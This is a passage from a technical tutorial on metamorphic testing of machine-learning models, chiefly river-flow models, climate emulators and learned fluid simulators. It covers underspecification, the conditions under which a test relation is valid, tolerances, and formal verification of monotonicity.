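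Real inputs are rarely identical, but when they differ only slightly, the training data contain little information for separating their effects. If temperature has a standard deviation of 1 and PET typically differs from it by 0.1, both wrong models still have an NSE of 0.99. Ordinary errors in measuring flow could easily hide the 0.01 shortfall from a perfect score. Temperature and PET are closely related in many real records, which is one reason hydrologists test how river-flow models respond to warming.

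### Equally accurate models that behave differently

The second problem is underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with about the same held-out accuracy. They contrast this with structural failure, in which the most accurate predictor has to use a misleading correlation, as in the river example, where wetness is unmeasured. When a procedure is underspecified, a model with the right causal behaviour may be among the most accurate, but held-out accuracy does not distinguish it from the others.

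The choice then depends on details of training. For example, gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, adjusts coefficients in small steps. If a linear model's coefficients start at zero, this method finds the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients. For the river with identical inputs, that fit is −1·PET − 1·T, which wrongly predicts that warming at fixed PET lowers the flow by 1.

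In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many models that are about equally good. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his warning that two models of the same data can "give different pictures of nature's mechanism".

D'Amour and colleagues show that underspecification can occur outside neural networks, using a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average length of infection D. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so a transmission rate of 0.3 per day with infections lasting 10 days gives the same growth rate, 0.2 per day, as 0.45 per day with infections lasting 4 days. In their simulations, models that fitted the early cases identically predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The epidemic model itself generated the data, so the model's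 form was exactly right and only its parameter values were uncertain.

In genetics, many variants nearly always occur together, so a model can predict a trait using any one variant from such a group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye, each using different representatives of these groups. The models were about equally accurate for British participants in a large health database, but their accuracy varied much more for non-British participants. The models' accuracy rankings in the two populations were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones.

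In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted the same speech recognition model six times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of the data. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the kind used in training. On a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that had done best on the first set did worst. A larger and more varied training set reduced the seed's influence on error gaps between groups of speakers but did not remove it.

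*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) reports a similar result for programs that choose a series of actions. Some relied on different inputs but behaved identically in their original setting, then diverged when conditions changed.

These findings suggest investigating a violation by retraining the model with several seeds and repeating the test. D'Amour and colleagues argue that a structural failure should appear in every copy, whereas variation between equally accurate copies indicates underspecification. Agreement between copies is harder to interpret, because every run of gradient descent from zero would return −1·PET − 1·T. All the copies would then make the same mistake, even though fitting the record does not require it.

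D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for any behaviour that held-out accuracy cannot guarantee. One kind of test they describe, the contrastive evaluation, is a metamorphic test.

### Sea temperature and carbon dioxide

Climate emulators, which are surrogates for physical models of the atmosphere, face the same problem on a larger scale. Sea temperatures and carbon dioxide (CO₂) have risen together for decades, so the historical record cannot easily separate their effects. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) examines emulators developed at the Allen Institute for AI. One was trained on simulations of 1940 to 2020 and reproduced that period well. When the researchers gave it the observed sea temperatures but held CO₂ at its 1979 level, near-surface air warmed by only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020, less than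 in the physical model it emulates. When they instead warmed the sea by 4 °C and left CO₂ at its historical levels, the emulator predicted that the land would cool.

To supply the missing combinations, the researchers ran nine five-year simulations in which the sea warmed steadily while CO₂ jumped to a new random level every 30 days, anywhere from a quarter to four times a central value. They trained a new emulator on these and earlier simulations. Its temperature response to a 4 °C warmer sea had a typical error of 0.22 °C compared with the physical model. An emulator of the same design, trained on the same number of simulated years but without the random CO₂ runs, had a larger error, which is good evidence that the correlated inputs were the main cause.

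Such a remedy requires a simulator. Models trained on real weather have only one history to learn from, so researchers sometimes remove the troublesome input instead. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, removed CO₂ from the inputs in a comparison of eight AI climate models, because a model can use its steady rise to identify when particular events occurred. But one of the Allen Institute's emulators underestimated the historical warming without CO₂, although it had reproduced that warming when given CO₂. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, tried hiding a random selection of inputs at each training step, so that the emulator could not depend too heavily on any one of them. The emulator still underestimated the warming trend for 2015 to 2024, but by 0.18 °C per decade instead of 0.28.

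The eight models Henn and colleagues compared scored similarly on many measures of the historical climate. But when the sea was 2 or 4 °C warmer, three predicted that the land would cool, which the researchers consider implausible. Others predicted that the land would warm more than the sea, as physical models do. This is weaker evidence of underspecification than the speech experiment, because the models also differ in design and in how they fill in sea temperatures over land.

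### The pneumonia case

The best-known example of an accurate model with a dangerous causal error comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, and one of those rules gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

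The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. Caruana (2017) adds in slides for a talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, their risk of dying would have been much higher than average. If hospitals had used the model to decide whom to admit, they could have sent home patients who needed intensive care to survive.

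The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they scored 0.86 for ranking patients by risk, while logistic regression, a simple statistical model, scored 0.77. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers still judged the neural networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the coefficient for asthma and change it. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma as well, but they did not know what similar patterns the networks contained.

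Their caution seems justified. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more accurate but still readable model to 14,199 patients from one of the original datasets. Asthma again appeared to protect patients. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

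A metamorphic test could have found the asthma problem in the neural networks without anyone looking inside them. The tester would change a patient's record from "no asthma" to "asthma", leave everything else unchanged and check that the predicted risk does not fall. The same test would work for chest pain, but only if the tester thought to write that relation.

Intensive care resembles the unmeasured wetness in the river example, except that asthma itself leads to the care. Under the hospitals' existing practice, asthma may really have lowered a pneumonia patient's overall risk of death. The relation should therefore state that asthma does not lower the risk when care stays the same, which is the comparison a doctor needs when deciding whether to admit a patient.

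### When a violation is a defect

One view is that a violation does not matter if the model only has to forecast under unchanged conditions. The river model with the wrong sign supports this view, since correcting its response to temperature would ruin its forecasts. A hospital that wanted to forecast next month's pneumonia deaths under its existing admissions practice should leave the asthma pattern in the model. Henn and colleagues likewise say that their tests with a warmer sea may not indicate how useful a model is in or near the historical climate.

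This defence is convincing only when satisfying the relation would make the model less accurate. It does not apply to the river with identical inputs, where −2·PET forecasts as well as the wrong models and also responds correctly to interventions. A forecaster gains nothing by keeping one of the wrong models, and risks worse forecasts if unusual weather breaks the usual link between temperature and evaporation.

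The requirement of unchanged conditions also covers the relationship between the inputs and everything the model does not measure. Suppose the monsoon weakens and wetness now falls by 0.2 for each unit of temperature, instead of rising by 0.5. The average flow then changes by −1 + 3 × (−0.2) = −1.6 per unit of temperature, but the model still predicts +0.5. Its forecasts are now poor, even though the physical effects of temperature and wetness on flow have not changed.

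Using a model can change the conditions that made its predictions accurate. The pneumonia predictions were accurate because asthmatic patients received intensive care. If hospitals had acted on the predictions and withheld that care, the predictions would have become wrong. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes such problems as "causal blind spots" in the use of prediction models for treatment decisions.

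A violation is therefore a defect whenever people use a model to answer "what if" questions or expect conditions to shift. Climate projections involve both. Henn and colleagues call guidance on unseen scenarios a primary goal of climate models, and conclude that AI models' ability to provide it is still a work in progress. A hydrologist who adds 3 °C to a temperature record to estimate future flows is asking about an intervention, so an error in the model's response to temperature causes an error in the estimate.

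A model can be fit for one purpose but not another. A flood-warning service could reasonably use the river model with the wrong sign to forecast tomorrow's flow, as long as it keeps checking the forecasts against the gauge. A water company planning reservoirs for a warmer climate should reject the model because it predicts more water when the river will have less.

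## Checking that a relation applies before using it

A metamorphic relation may hold for most rivers but fail in a particular basin or season, or for a very large change to the input. If the tester overlooks this, a correct prediction can look like an error.

### Conditions for a valid change

The system must stay within the conditions under which the relation holds. In a basin without snow or ice, warming lowers the flow because more water evaporates. In a basin with a glacier, warming also melts old ice, so an increase in flow may be correct. Wi and Steinschneider therefore expect lower flow after warming only in regions without glaciers. The change itself can also move the system outside the required conditions. If a tester warms a winter day from −1 °C to 2 °C, precipitation that would have settled as snow may fall as rain and reach the river sooner.

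The change must also be small enough not to alter properties of the system that the model treats as fixed. A river-flow model may treat vegetation as constant, but a much wetter climate could eventually turn grassland into forest, which returns more water to the air. Reichert and colleagues raised precipitation by only 10%, assuming this would not fundamentally change vegetation or soil. They note that stronger changes could produce more complex responses.

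When a tester changes one input, the inputs that depend on it must change too, unless the tester wants to measure a direct effect. Many river-flow models take long-term averages as inputs alongside the daily weather. If a basin's average rainfall is 3 mm a day and the tester raises every daily value by 10%, the average should rise to 3.3 mm. Otherwise the two inputs contradict each other. To check whether this mattered, Reichert and colleagues trained another LSTM without such averages, and it responded to extra rain in much the same way.

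Warming affects several inputs. Wi and Steinschneider recalculated PET from the warmer temperatures. They adjusted vapour pressure, a measure of moisture in the air, for a model that uses it, because the dataset estimates it from the day's minimum temperature. They also tried updating each basin's long-term climate figures, such as its average temperature and the share of its precipitation that falls as snow. This made the predictions of their regional neural networks unstable, while a network trained on basins across the United States was more stable. The result of a test can therefore depend on which inputs the tester updates.

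The test must use the same time scale as the relation. Reichert and colleagues point out that a flood travels faster when the water is higher. After heavier rain, the flood may arrive and pass earlier, so as it recedes, the flow can briefly be lower than it would have been with less rain. The invented figures below, in m³/s, show how this could look at a gauge.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Average |
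|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original storm | 20 | 60 | 100 | 70 | 40 | 58 |
| 10% more rain | 24 | 78 | 110 | 66 | 37 | 63 |

The extra rain raises both the peak and the average flow. If the tester required the flow to be at least as high in every hour, this correct prediction would violate the relation in hours 4 and 5. Snow causes a similar problem over a season because warming melts it earlier, which raises the flow at first and lowers it later.

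Finally, the relation must hold in each case the tester applies it to, not only on average. Suppose warming lowers the yearly flow by 3 mm in nine basins but raises it by 7 mm in a tenth, which has a melting glacier. Flow falls by 2 mm on average. A tester who applied the relation "warming does not raise flow" to every basin would wrongly count a correct prediction for the tenth as a violation. The average fall justifies applying the relation only to the model's average prediction for all ten basins.

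The same distinction appears in causal theory. According to *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (2013), a cause has a positive monotonic effect only if raising it by intervention would not lower the outcome for any individual, whatever other interventions take place. In *Minimal sufficient causation and directed acyclic graphs* (2009), an arrow in a causal graph has a sign only if its effect is monotonic in this sense. Testers who multiply signs along a path therefore need each sign to hold in every case.

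### Isolated and realistic changes

Reichert and colleagues changed one input at a time because this makes the correct response easier to predict. A realistic climate scenario would change rain and temperature together, and these can have opposite effects on flow. Suppose warming lowers a month's flow by 4.5 mm while rainfall rises by 6 mm. If half the extra rain reaches the river, the flow falls by 1.5 mm. If 90% reaches it, the flow rises by 0.9 mm. A tester who does not know this share cannot tell whether the flow should rise or fall.

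Historical records show the same ambiguity. Reichert and colleagues cite a worldwide analysis which found that runoff had decreased in parts of Europe and Canada where precipitation had increased. Those regions had also become warmer, so the finding does not contradict the relation that more rain increases runoff when nothing else changes.

Changing one input in isolation may break positivity by creating a combination of inputs that is absent from the training data. Across the 531 US basins that Wi and Steinschneider examined, daily temperature and sunlight had a median correlation of 0.85. Adding 4 °C without changing the sunlight therefore creates days that are unusually warm for the amount of sunlight they receive. Wi and Steinschneider warn that tests with such unfamiliar inputs may be unreliable for machine learning models. They recommend also testing scenarios that preserve the physical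 links between inputs, such as those between temperature, humidity and extreme rain. Climate models could supply these scenarios, but researchers often apply statistical corrections to the models' output, which can distort the links.

Despite this objection, a violation is still a fault if the model will receive similar inputs in use, as it probably will in climate projections. Wi and Steinschneider note that projections show clear rises in temperature but smaller or less certain changes in the other factors that drive evaporation, so the historical correlations will also weaken in future weather.

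Some combinations of input values are impossible, not just rare. If a day's temperature ranges from 10 °C to 14 °C and the tester raises only the minimum by 5 °C, the minimum becomes 15 °C, which is higher than the maximum. No relation about the world applies to such a day, so the model's response to it isn't evidence for or against the model.

### Learning the limits from test runs

Testers can also look for a relation's limits by running a program many times and recording when the relation fails. In *Bug or not Bug?*, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) tried this on a simple calculator with 100 random pairs of digits. One of their relations required the result to increase when both numbers were multiplied by the same constant greater than 1. This failed for addition only when both numbers were 0, and for multiplication only when either number was 0. For subtraction, it failed whenever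 the first number was not larger than the second. For example, 2 − 5 is −3, and tripling both numbers lowers the result to −9.

The researchers then ran the test results through a program that searches logs for patterns. It found the condition for subtraction once they had told it to compare the sizes of the two numbers. They tested the method only on this calculator.

The same team applied the idea more widely with a method called MetaTrimmer, which they present in *Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations* (2023). It has three steps:

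1. Generate random inputs.
2. Change each input as the relations specify, run the program on both versions and log any violations.
3. Inspect the log. A relation that always holds applies to the program, and one that never holds does not. If the results are mixed, look for a condition that separates the passes from the violations.

The team tried six relations on 25 functions that process lists of numbers, such as the sum and the variance. Earlier researchers had labelled the relation as not always applicable in 35 of these 150 pairings. When the lists contained only positive whole numbers, five of the 35 failed in every run. Testers who relied on a yes-or-no label would therefore discard many relations that they could still use within limits.

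The results also depended on the range of inputs. Under one relation, multiplying every number in a list by a positive constant should not lower the result. For the sum, this relation held in every run with positive numbers but in only 46% of runs when the lists could include negative ones, because multiplying a negative total can make it more negative. The researchers inspected the violations by hand and found that most of them across the 25 functions involved negative numbers, and that empty lists caused violations or crashes. They call this inspection tedious and plan to automate it.

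Limits inferred from a program's own runs can reproduce the program's faults, just as relations mined from those runs can. Suppose a flood model wrongly predicts lower peaks as storms grow beyond 80 mm. A tester relying on its log would infer that the rainfall relation applies only up to 80 mm, and would exclude the storms for which the model is wrong. The tester can use the log to find where the model violates the relation, but needs knowledge of the river to decide whether the relation applies there.

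### Screening relations before running them

Li and colleagues decide whether a relation applies before they test the model. They treat this as a separate task from proposing relations. Their earlier framework, *NOETHER* (2026), helps to organise candidates according to mathematical properties such as symmetry, but does not certify that a candidate is valid for a particular model. To admit a relation as a test of a learned fluid simulator, they require four conditions:

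1. The relation has a basis in physics or in how the software should work.
2. The case meets the preconditions of the change. An exact mirror test, for example, needs a symmetric channel.
3. The boundaries keep their meaning after the change, and the tester can match each output to its counterpart. In a mirrored flow, the inlet must still be an inlet, and sideways velocities must change sign.
4. The tolerance is larger than the error in the calculation that measures the violation.

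Testers keep a relation that meets all four conditions. If the preconditions or boundaries match only approximately, they use the relation as a stress test and treat violations as weaker evidence. They defer a relation when they cannot yet show that the tolerance exceeds the measurement error, and reject it when the physics or the boundaries rule it out. These conditions show what the tester is assuming, but a tester who misunderstands the physics could still accept a false relation.

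For each retained relation, the researchers keep a record that another tester could check and run. A shortened record for the flood test with 10% more rain might look like this:

| Entry | Flood test |
|---|---|
| Basis | Extra rain adds water to the basin |
| Change | Multiply each hour's rain by 1.1 |
| Preconditions | No snow, the same soil wetness before the storm, and no dam upstream that holds back more water when forecasts are worse |
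| Comparison | Peak flow in the two predictions |
| Tolerance | 1 m³/s, with the reason for choosing it |
| Exclusions | Storms larger than the local climate could produce |
| Meaning of a violation | The model responds wrongly to rain, though the code may have no bug |

The outcome of a test can be more than a pass or a violation. Li and colleagues also allow for cases where a precondition is missing, where the change took the case outside the relation's range, where numerical error could explain the difference, or where the evidence is incomplete. They measure the size of the violation separately from how far the case departs from the relation's conditions. For the mirror test, they calculate the departure as

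D = m / (m + 1)

where m is the worst mismatch between a reflected mesh point and its nearest real counterpart, in typical distances between neighbouring points. A perfectly symmetric mesh scores 0, and the mesh they used for flow past a cylinder scored 0.51. Only a large violation with a small departure counts as an inconsistency in the model. The scores are not comparable between relations, because m measures something different for each.

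### Tolerance and measurement error

The condition on tolerance matters because the calculation that checks a relation can be less exact than the relation itself. Suppose a tester wants to confirm that the slope of x² at x = 1 is 2, and estimates the slope from two points a distance h apart:

((1 + h)² − 1²) / h = 2 + h

The estimate is too high by h even though the function is exactly right, so with points 0.1 apart, the function would fail a test with a tolerance of 0.01.

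Conservation checks on fluids have the same problem. In an incompressible fluid, as much flows into any small region as flows out. The divergence, which is the net outflow per unit of volume, is therefore zero:

∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity. A surrogate predicts velocities only at the points of a mesh, so the tester has to estimate the divergence from neighbouring points. Li and colleagues applied their estimator to a flow whose true divergence was zero, using meshes of nine resolutions. The error shrank almost exactly in proportion to the spacing between points. On a mesh of the scale they used for the surrogate, the estimator returned 1.343 instead of zero, close to the 1.337 that they had derived mathematically. Any smaller tolerance would have failed a perfect prediction of that flow. They do not yet have a general formula for irregular meshes.

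### Results on learned fluid simulators

The main surrogate that Li and colleagues tested, MeshGraphNets, is a neural network that passes information between neighbouring points of a mesh. It predicts how an incompressible fluid flows past a cylinder.

Under their simplest relation, renumbering the mesh points should only renumber the predictions. They kept this relation, and the two sets of predictions matched exactly. The network's design guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms that the surrounding software handles the mesh correctly. This check can still be useful for other designs, since the power-grid model that Nair and colleagues tested violated a similar relation.

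Mirror symmetry was harder to apply because the cylinder was 7.2 mm off-centre and some reflected points landed about one mesh spacing from the nearest real point. The researchers therefore used the relation only as a stress test. The surrogate violated it at all ten moments they checked in one simulation. The median relative difference, which is the overall size of the difference divided by the size of the field, was 0.737, about four times the error expected from the mismatched points. They then extended the test to six versions of the surrogate and three simulations and found the same pattern in all 180 checks, although many checks used consecutive moments and so were not independent.

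The surrogate's median error over one time step was 0.0216, about one thirty-fourth of the median symmetry violation. The two figures measure different things, so the researchers treat the ratio as a rough order of magnitude. The surrogate also starts from the known current velocity and predicts only the change, which helps keep the one-step error small.

In the test with the off-centre cylinder, the mesh might have caused or exaggerated the violation. Li and colleagues therefore built a perfectly symmetric channel without a cylinder, where the exact relation applied. The relative difference there was 1.10, and all 18 checks in the larger set of tests failed. These results show that the surrogate has not learned exact symmetry, but not how large the violation would be in ordinary use, because an empty channel is unlike the flows in the training data.

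The researchers deferred the test of zero divergence because even the original simulation's velocities had a substantial estimated divergence. They could not tell how much of it came from the estimator and how much from the simulation. Instead, they compared the surrogate's divergence with the simulation's, and the two differed by less than 1%. This comparison requires the simulation's output, which metamorphic testing is meant to do without. The threshold was also loose, since a surrogate would fail only if its divergence was more than 50% greater than the simulation's. A pass therefore does not show that the surrogate conserves mass.

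Conservation was easier to test on surrogates for two simpler equations, where opposite edges of the region are joined so that nothing can leave. The reference simulation's small drift gave the researchers a usable measure of numerical error, and the surrogates drifted more than this in all 24 tests. The same surrogates passed all 24 tests of another relation, which requires the prediction to shift by the same amount as the input when the whole input is shifted sideways. The researchers rejected this relation where the edges had fixed values, because a shift would create a different physical problem.

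They also screened relations for air flowing past an aircraft wing section at close to the speed of sound. Air is compressible at such speeds, and its density varied by a median factor of 2.25 across the region. The relation ∇·u = 0 is then physically false, so the researchers rejected it. The correct relation includes the density ρ:

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0

They deferred this relation because they could not establish the numerical error. They rejected mirror symmetry because the wing section was tilted into the flow, and kept the renumbering relation, which held exactly in all 60 tests. They had trained this surrogate on only six simulations, and its one-step error was large. This did not affect the screening decisions, which concern the physics and the measurement rather than the model's quality.

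### Tests with planted faults

Li and colleagues also planted ten faults in the software around the cylinder surrogate to see which relations would catch them. At least one relation caught five of the ten:

| Relation | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| Conservation, compared with the simulation | Two errors at the boundaries, and an output left in the model's internal units |
| Mirror symmetry | Swapped velocity components, and scrambled connections between mesh points |
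| Renumbering | None |

The surrogate violated mirror symmetry even without a fault, so the researchers counted a fault as caught by this relation only if it changed the size of the violation by at least 50%. A tester with an unfamiliar model would have no fault-free version to compare it with.

Repeating the tests on six versions of the surrogate with five random seeds each gave 30 trials per fault. In every trial, the relations caught the same four faults and missed the same five. They caught the scrambled connections in all 20 trials on four versions, but in none of the ten trials on the two versions with wider or deeper networks. Testing only one version would have given a misleading impression of how reliably the relations catch this fault.

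A further experiment shows that tests can miss a fault that has the same symmetry as they do. The researchers set the sideways velocity to zero at some of the mesh points, chosen by number. The renumbering relation caught this fault on every version, even when it affected 99% of the points. When they set the velocity to zero at every point, no relation caught the fault, because it no longer depended on the numbering and a sideways velocity of zero is its own mirror image. More tests of the same relations would not reveal such a fault, so the tester needs a relation that checks a different property.

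The researchers wrote the ten faults themselves, and the five that the relations caught were gross errors, so this result is weak evidence of how many real faults the relations would find. Most of the other evidence also comes from a single task, flow past a cylinder, so the violation rates may not hold for other flows or shapes.

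## Choosing test inputs and judging the results

A tester who has a valid relation still has to choose which pairs of inputs to run and decide what the predictions show about the model.

### Changing observed cases and sweeping one input

Recorded cases are the simplest source inputs. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues used them in *veriFIRE* (2026) to test a neural network that helps detect wildfires from aircraft. They took 2,011 recorded infrared backgrounds without fires, added an artificial fire signal to each, and strengthened the signal up to twofold. The network's confidence that there is a fire should not fall as the signal gets stronger. Recorded cases contain realistic combinations of inputs but few extremes, so a hydrologist may want to add source inputs from the wettest and driest periods.

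A sweep raises one input in steps and records the prediction at each step. In this invented sweep, the tester multiplies a storm's rainfall by ever larger factors:

| Rain | Original | +10% | +20% | +30% | +40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted peak (m³/s) | 120 | 131 | 138 | 133 | 141 |

The predicted peak falls by 5 m³/s between +20% and +30%, but a tester who compares each follow-up prediction only with the source prediction finds no violation, because every follow-up prediction is above 120 m³/s. Refaeli and colleagues compared each stronger signal only with the original, so their test would miss a similar dip.

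Comparing only neighbouring steps can also fail. If the tolerance is 1 m³/s and the fall of 5 m³/s is spread over ten small steps, each step passes. The tester can avoid both problems by comparing each prediction with the highest prediction at any lower rainfall.

### Random pairs and directed search

Random sampling can reach inputs that are missing from the record, though it can also produce unrealistic combinations, such as heavy snowfall on a hot day. To make a pair, the tester draws a source input at random, then draws a higher value for the chosen variable and keeps the others fixed. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) describes a version called adaptive random testing, which spreads the pairs more evenly. It starts with 100 random pairs. To add another, it generates 50 candidates and keeps the one least like the pairs already chosen. Two pairs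 count as different if their midpoints are far apart or one involves a much larger change than the other.

Directed search uses earlier results to choose the next pair. The method in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (2022) keeps the inputs whose results depart furthest from the relation and changes them slightly to generate new pairs. For a flood model, a search might start from a storm where extra rain barely raises the peak, then vary that storm until extra rain lowers the peak. Directed search finds violations efficiently, but the share of violations among the searched pairs is a poor estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the search concentrates on the inputs where the model does worst.

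### Searching with a transparent approximation

Sharma and Wehrheim's main contribution is verification-based testing, a directed search that works even when the tester can run a model but not inspect it. It relies on a decision tree, a model that reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no conditions.

Their example is a tree that predicts the size of loan a bank will grant. A longer employment contract should not reduce the loan if everything else stays the same. The tree correctly predicts the loans of all five past customers, and those customers are consistent with the relation. But for someone with an income of $30,000, raising the contract length from 9 to 10 lowers the prediction from "high" to "medium". Software can find such a pair by examining the tree's conditions. The method uses this to test models that are harder to examine:

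1. Run the model on a set of inputs, most of them random, and record its predictions.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce those predictions.
3. Translate the tree into a logical formula and ask a solver for two inputs that violate the relation. The solver is a program that either finds values meeting a set of conditions or proves that there are none.
4. Obtain more pairs by ruling out values the solver has already returned, or by reversing conditions in the tree.
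5. Run the real model on these pairs. If any pair violates the relation, report it and stop.
6. Otherwise, add the inputs on which the tree and the model disagree to the tree's training data, and return to step 2.

Step 5 ensures that every reported violation occurs in the real model, but the search can still miss violations because the tree may satisfy a relation that the model violates. For seven of the 90 models in the experiment, the solver found no violation in the first tree, so the search ended without testing any pair on the real model.

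Sharma and Wehrheim trained the 90 models by applying nine learning methods to ten datasets. They allowed each testing method about 1,000 pairs per model and repeated every experiment ten times.

| Testing method | Models in which it found a violation |
|---|---|
| Verification-based testing | 68 |
| Adaptive random testing | 58 |
| Ordinary random testing, with a standard tool | 42 |

Verification-based testing was also the fastest. Only this method found violations in two models from a learning method that is supposed to enforce monotonic relations. However, it missed violations in nine models where random testing found them. All nine came from two datasets that the models fitted poorly, and the trees seem to have approximated these models badly. A tester with enough time should therefore use both methods. Nobody knows how many of the 90 models contain a violation, so we can rank the methods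 from these results but can't tell what share of the faulty models each one missed.

Some of the violations may not be faults, because Sharma and Wehrheim chose the relations partly from their own assumptions about each subject. For example, they assumed that a person's predicted chance of earning at least $50,000 should not fall with age, which is doubtful because people retire.

### Proving that there is no violation

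If the tester can inspect the model, a solver can sometimes examine the model rather than an approximation of it. The solver either finds a violation or proves that none exists within stated input ranges, a proof that no number of sampled pairs can provide.

Tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, are well suited to formal verification. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) trained ensembles of 100 trees to predict where an earthquake will make the ground spread sideways, using data from 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. Stronger shaking should not lower the predicted risk. A solver found a violation in an ordinary ensemble within a second. For an ensemble trained to respond monotonically to shaking, the solver took 480 seconds to prove that there was no violation.

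Kumar also found a much faster proof. If no single tree's output falls as shaking increases, the sum of the trees' outputs cannot fall either, so the solver can check the trees one at a time. The 100 checks took 0.6 seconds in total. This method can prove that a model satisfies the relation but not that it violates it, because a fall in one tree's output may be offset by a rise in another's. The proof covers only peak ground accelerations from 0.33 to 0.57 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

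Neural networks are harder. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that searches for the smallest slope of the prediction with respect to the chosen input:

U = min ∂f/∂x

where the minimum is over all inputs in the permitted range. If U is zero or more, the prediction never falls as x rises. The method works for networks built from ReLUs, simple units that output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged. Such a network consists of many linear pieces, so existing optimisation software can search them.

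The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the size of the network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that checking whether a ReLU network is monotonic is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. The problem is at least as hard, and probably harder, for networks with smooth S-shaped functions. LSTMs use such functions, so proofs for river-flow models are likely to be difficult.

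These results describe the worst case, and some useful questions about real networks can still be answered in practice. The wildfire network has 92,481 parameters, and Refaeli and colleagues settled all 2,011 of their monotonicity questions in under five minutes each. They proved the relation for 1,134 backgrounds and found counterexamples for the other 877. Each question varied only the strength of the fire signal, so each proof covers only one background and one fire pattern. The relation also counted any drop in confidence as a violation, so the counterexamples may include drops too small to matter.

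The researchers then varied four numbers at once, requiring the network to detect a fire whatever its exact position, blur and strength. The solver settled 760 of these cases but reached its four-hour limit on 1,251. Multiplying a whole storm by one factor varies only one number, so a similar approach might work for rainfall tests of a ReLU network.

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) presents an algorithm that still gives upper and lower bounds if it runs out of time before finding an exact answer. If the upper bound on the largest fall in a prediction is below the tolerance, the tester can accept the model without knowing the exact figure.

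### Tolerance, violation rate and size

Most river models are too complex for such proofs, so testers usually have to judge them from a sample of pairs. The tolerance should cover numerical error and any change too small to affect how people use the model. The tester should choose it before running the tests, because it is easy to find a tolerance afterwards that gives the desired result. A percentage may suit rivers of different sizes better than a fixed tolerance, because a fall of 1 m³/s is trivial in a flood of 1,000 m³/s but large in a stream carrying 2 m³/s.

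The violation rate, which is the share of tested pairs that violate the relation, can mislead if reported without the size of the violations. Suppose a tester runs two flood models on the same 1,000 pairs. Model A violates the relation in 200 pairs, with its prediction falling by 1.5 m³/s in each, while model B violates it in five, with its prediction falling by 60 m³/s in each.

| | Rate with a tolerance of 1 m³/s | Rate with a tolerance of 2 m³/s | Largest fall |
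|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 0% | 1.5 m³/s |
| Model B | 0.5% | 0.5% | 60 m³/s |

Model A looks much worse than model B at the first tolerance and perfect at the second, but model B is more dangerous for flood warnings whichever tolerance is used. A useful report therefore gives the tolerance, the violation rate, the typical and largest violations, and the conditions in which they occurred.

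Kumar's results also show why the size of a violation matters. He ran 120 sweeps of shaking strength on ensembles trained without monotonic constraints, and every sweep contained a violation. In the violation the solver found, the model's output fell by 0.15 on the log-odds scale, which would lower a predicted risk of 50% to about 46%. The solver does not necessarily return the largest violation, so the worst fall could be greater.

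### Repeated training and random outputs

Sharma and Wehrheim point out that, because training usually involves chance, the same learning method could produce one monotonic model and one non-monotonic model from the same data. For a hydrologist deciding whether a particular model is safe to use, that model's violations are evidence against using it, even if other copies pass. To find out whether the training method tends to produce such violations, the hydrologist has to train several copies with different random seeds. Testing ten copies on 1,000 pairs each gives only ten independent observations of the training method, not 10,000.

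Some software gives a different output each time it runs on the same input, so a single pair of runs can violate a relation by chance. Guderlei and Mayer (2007), in *Statistical Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running the program many times on both inputs and comparing the two sets of outputs with a statistical test. The choice of test depends on the relation. Yoo, in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, applied the method to a program that uses random moves to choose features for a software release. Listing the candidate features in a different order should not change the quality of the solution, so he tested whether the two sets of solution scores differed.

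A directional relation needs a one-sided test. Suppose a flood model with random outputs predicts an average peak of 120 m³/s over 30 runs of the original storm, and 118 m³/s over 30 runs with 10% more rain. The predictions in each set have a standard deviation of 5 m³/s. The standard error of the difference is

√(5²/30 + 5²/30) ≈ 1.29 m³/s

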